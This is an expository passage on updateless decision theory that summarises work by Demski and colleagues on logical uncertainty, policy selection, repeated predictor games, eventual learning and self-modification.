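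The workshop notes propose an algorithm, UDT 1.5, that handles both cases. It assigns weights to theories such as PA plus "the billionth digit of π is even" and PA plus "the billionth digit of π is odd". One of them is inconsistent, but the agent's makers couldn't tell which. The algorithm samples valid proofs in these theories at random, with probabilities that depend on their length. It uses proofs about what would follow if it ran a given program to estimate that program's expected payoff, then runs the program with the highest estimate. The chosen program can pay the predictor without computing the digit, and can compute the digit before taking a plain bet. The notes say the algorithm gives the right answers with suitable weights, but they don't say how to choose them.

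Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) uses a logical inductor instead. On day n, the agent chooses a policy using the inductor's prices from some much earlier day, f(n). The policy can use everything the inductor has learned by day n. In the long run, this agent pays if the digit is too hard for the inductor to compute by day f(n).

Choosing a policy early also helps in Newcomb's problem if the predictor has less computing power than the agent. An agent that thinks for long enough can work out what the predictor has done, and taking both boxes will then look better by $1,000. If the predictor foresees this, he leaves the opaque box empty. But Demski's agent chooses its policy with a short calculation that the predictor can reproduce, so it does best to choose a policy of taking one box.

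The method doesn't specify how to choose f. If f grows more slowly, the agent pays in games about easier digits, but it takes longer to reach sensible policies because its early prices are poor. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" for this reason. A commenter suggested using an even earlier day, f(f(n)), to decide how to use the prices from day f(n), but choosing that earlier day presents the same problem. Demski is also fairly sure that the method fails on Troll Bridge, because the inductor will find the Löbian proof by day f(n) if f keeps growing.

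In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski adds that UDT lacks the tools to coordinate with other agents, and suggests that this is connected to its problems with logical uncertainty.

### Paying every week

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), also by Demski, tests the theory with a predictor who comes back every week and uses the same digit each time. The agent's prior doesn't change, so if paying was worthwhile the first week, it is worthwhile every later week. After 100 weeks she has paid $10,000 for a prize she has known all along to be impossible. Demski expects even readers who would pay once to start to feel that she is wasting her money.

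He thinks the underlying problem is that UDT can prevent an agent from learning. An agent that has to learn what its world is like needs a broad prior that gives some probability to many strange worlds. In one such world, lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update on observations. If the agent initially gives this world a probability of one half, it will refuse to pay on Earth whenever the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950. Even at a probability of one in a million, a reward of $5 billion would be enough to make it refuse. The agent may have seen overwhelming evidence that it is on Earth, but it doesn't use this evidence to discount the lizards.

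Demski considers a requirement he calls eventual learning. The agent always chooses its policy using its beliefs from some earlier time, and that earlier time advances without limit. For example, in week t it might use its beliefs from week t/2. If it learned the digit in week 10, it would stop paying in week 20, but it could still pay in a game about a digit it had only just learned.

One objection is that an agent who foresees this change will want to prevent it. She now believes it would be a mistake to stop paying in week 20, so she would rather bind herself to continue. Demski replies that this assumes she should trust her present beliefs. He imagines an AI that knows exactly what humans value but is unsure which of two priors represents human beliefs. It should find out which prior is right and use it, even though this changes the prior from which it chooses. He thinks people are in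 a similar position because they are still working out which prior they endorse. He doesn't claim that eventual learning is the correct requirement, and he leaves open how quickly the earlier time should move.

He also discusses a suggestion by Garrabrant and others that an agent should treat its hypotheses as parties to a bargain. The hypothesis that the digit is even might agree to give up $100 to benefit the hypothesis that it is odd, as part of a wider deal, without agreeing to do so every week forever. Demski says this idea is hand-wavy and needs proper development.

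*Understanding Trust* examines when an agent would want to change its own way of deciding. Demski and colleagues prove that a follower of UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, as long as its payoffs depend only on how it effectively behaves. For any such policy, another policy produces the same behaviour without self-modification. The two have the same payoffs, so the agent gains nothing by modifying itself.

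Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 chooses its entire policy in a single calculation, while a realistic agent has to think again as situations arise. They prove similar results for UDT 1.0, but only by assuming that the agent has no trouble coordinating with itself. The theorem for UDT 1.1 also takes the agent's prior as given, whatever it is, so an agent that expected to meet the lizards would satisfy it too and would see no reason to change.
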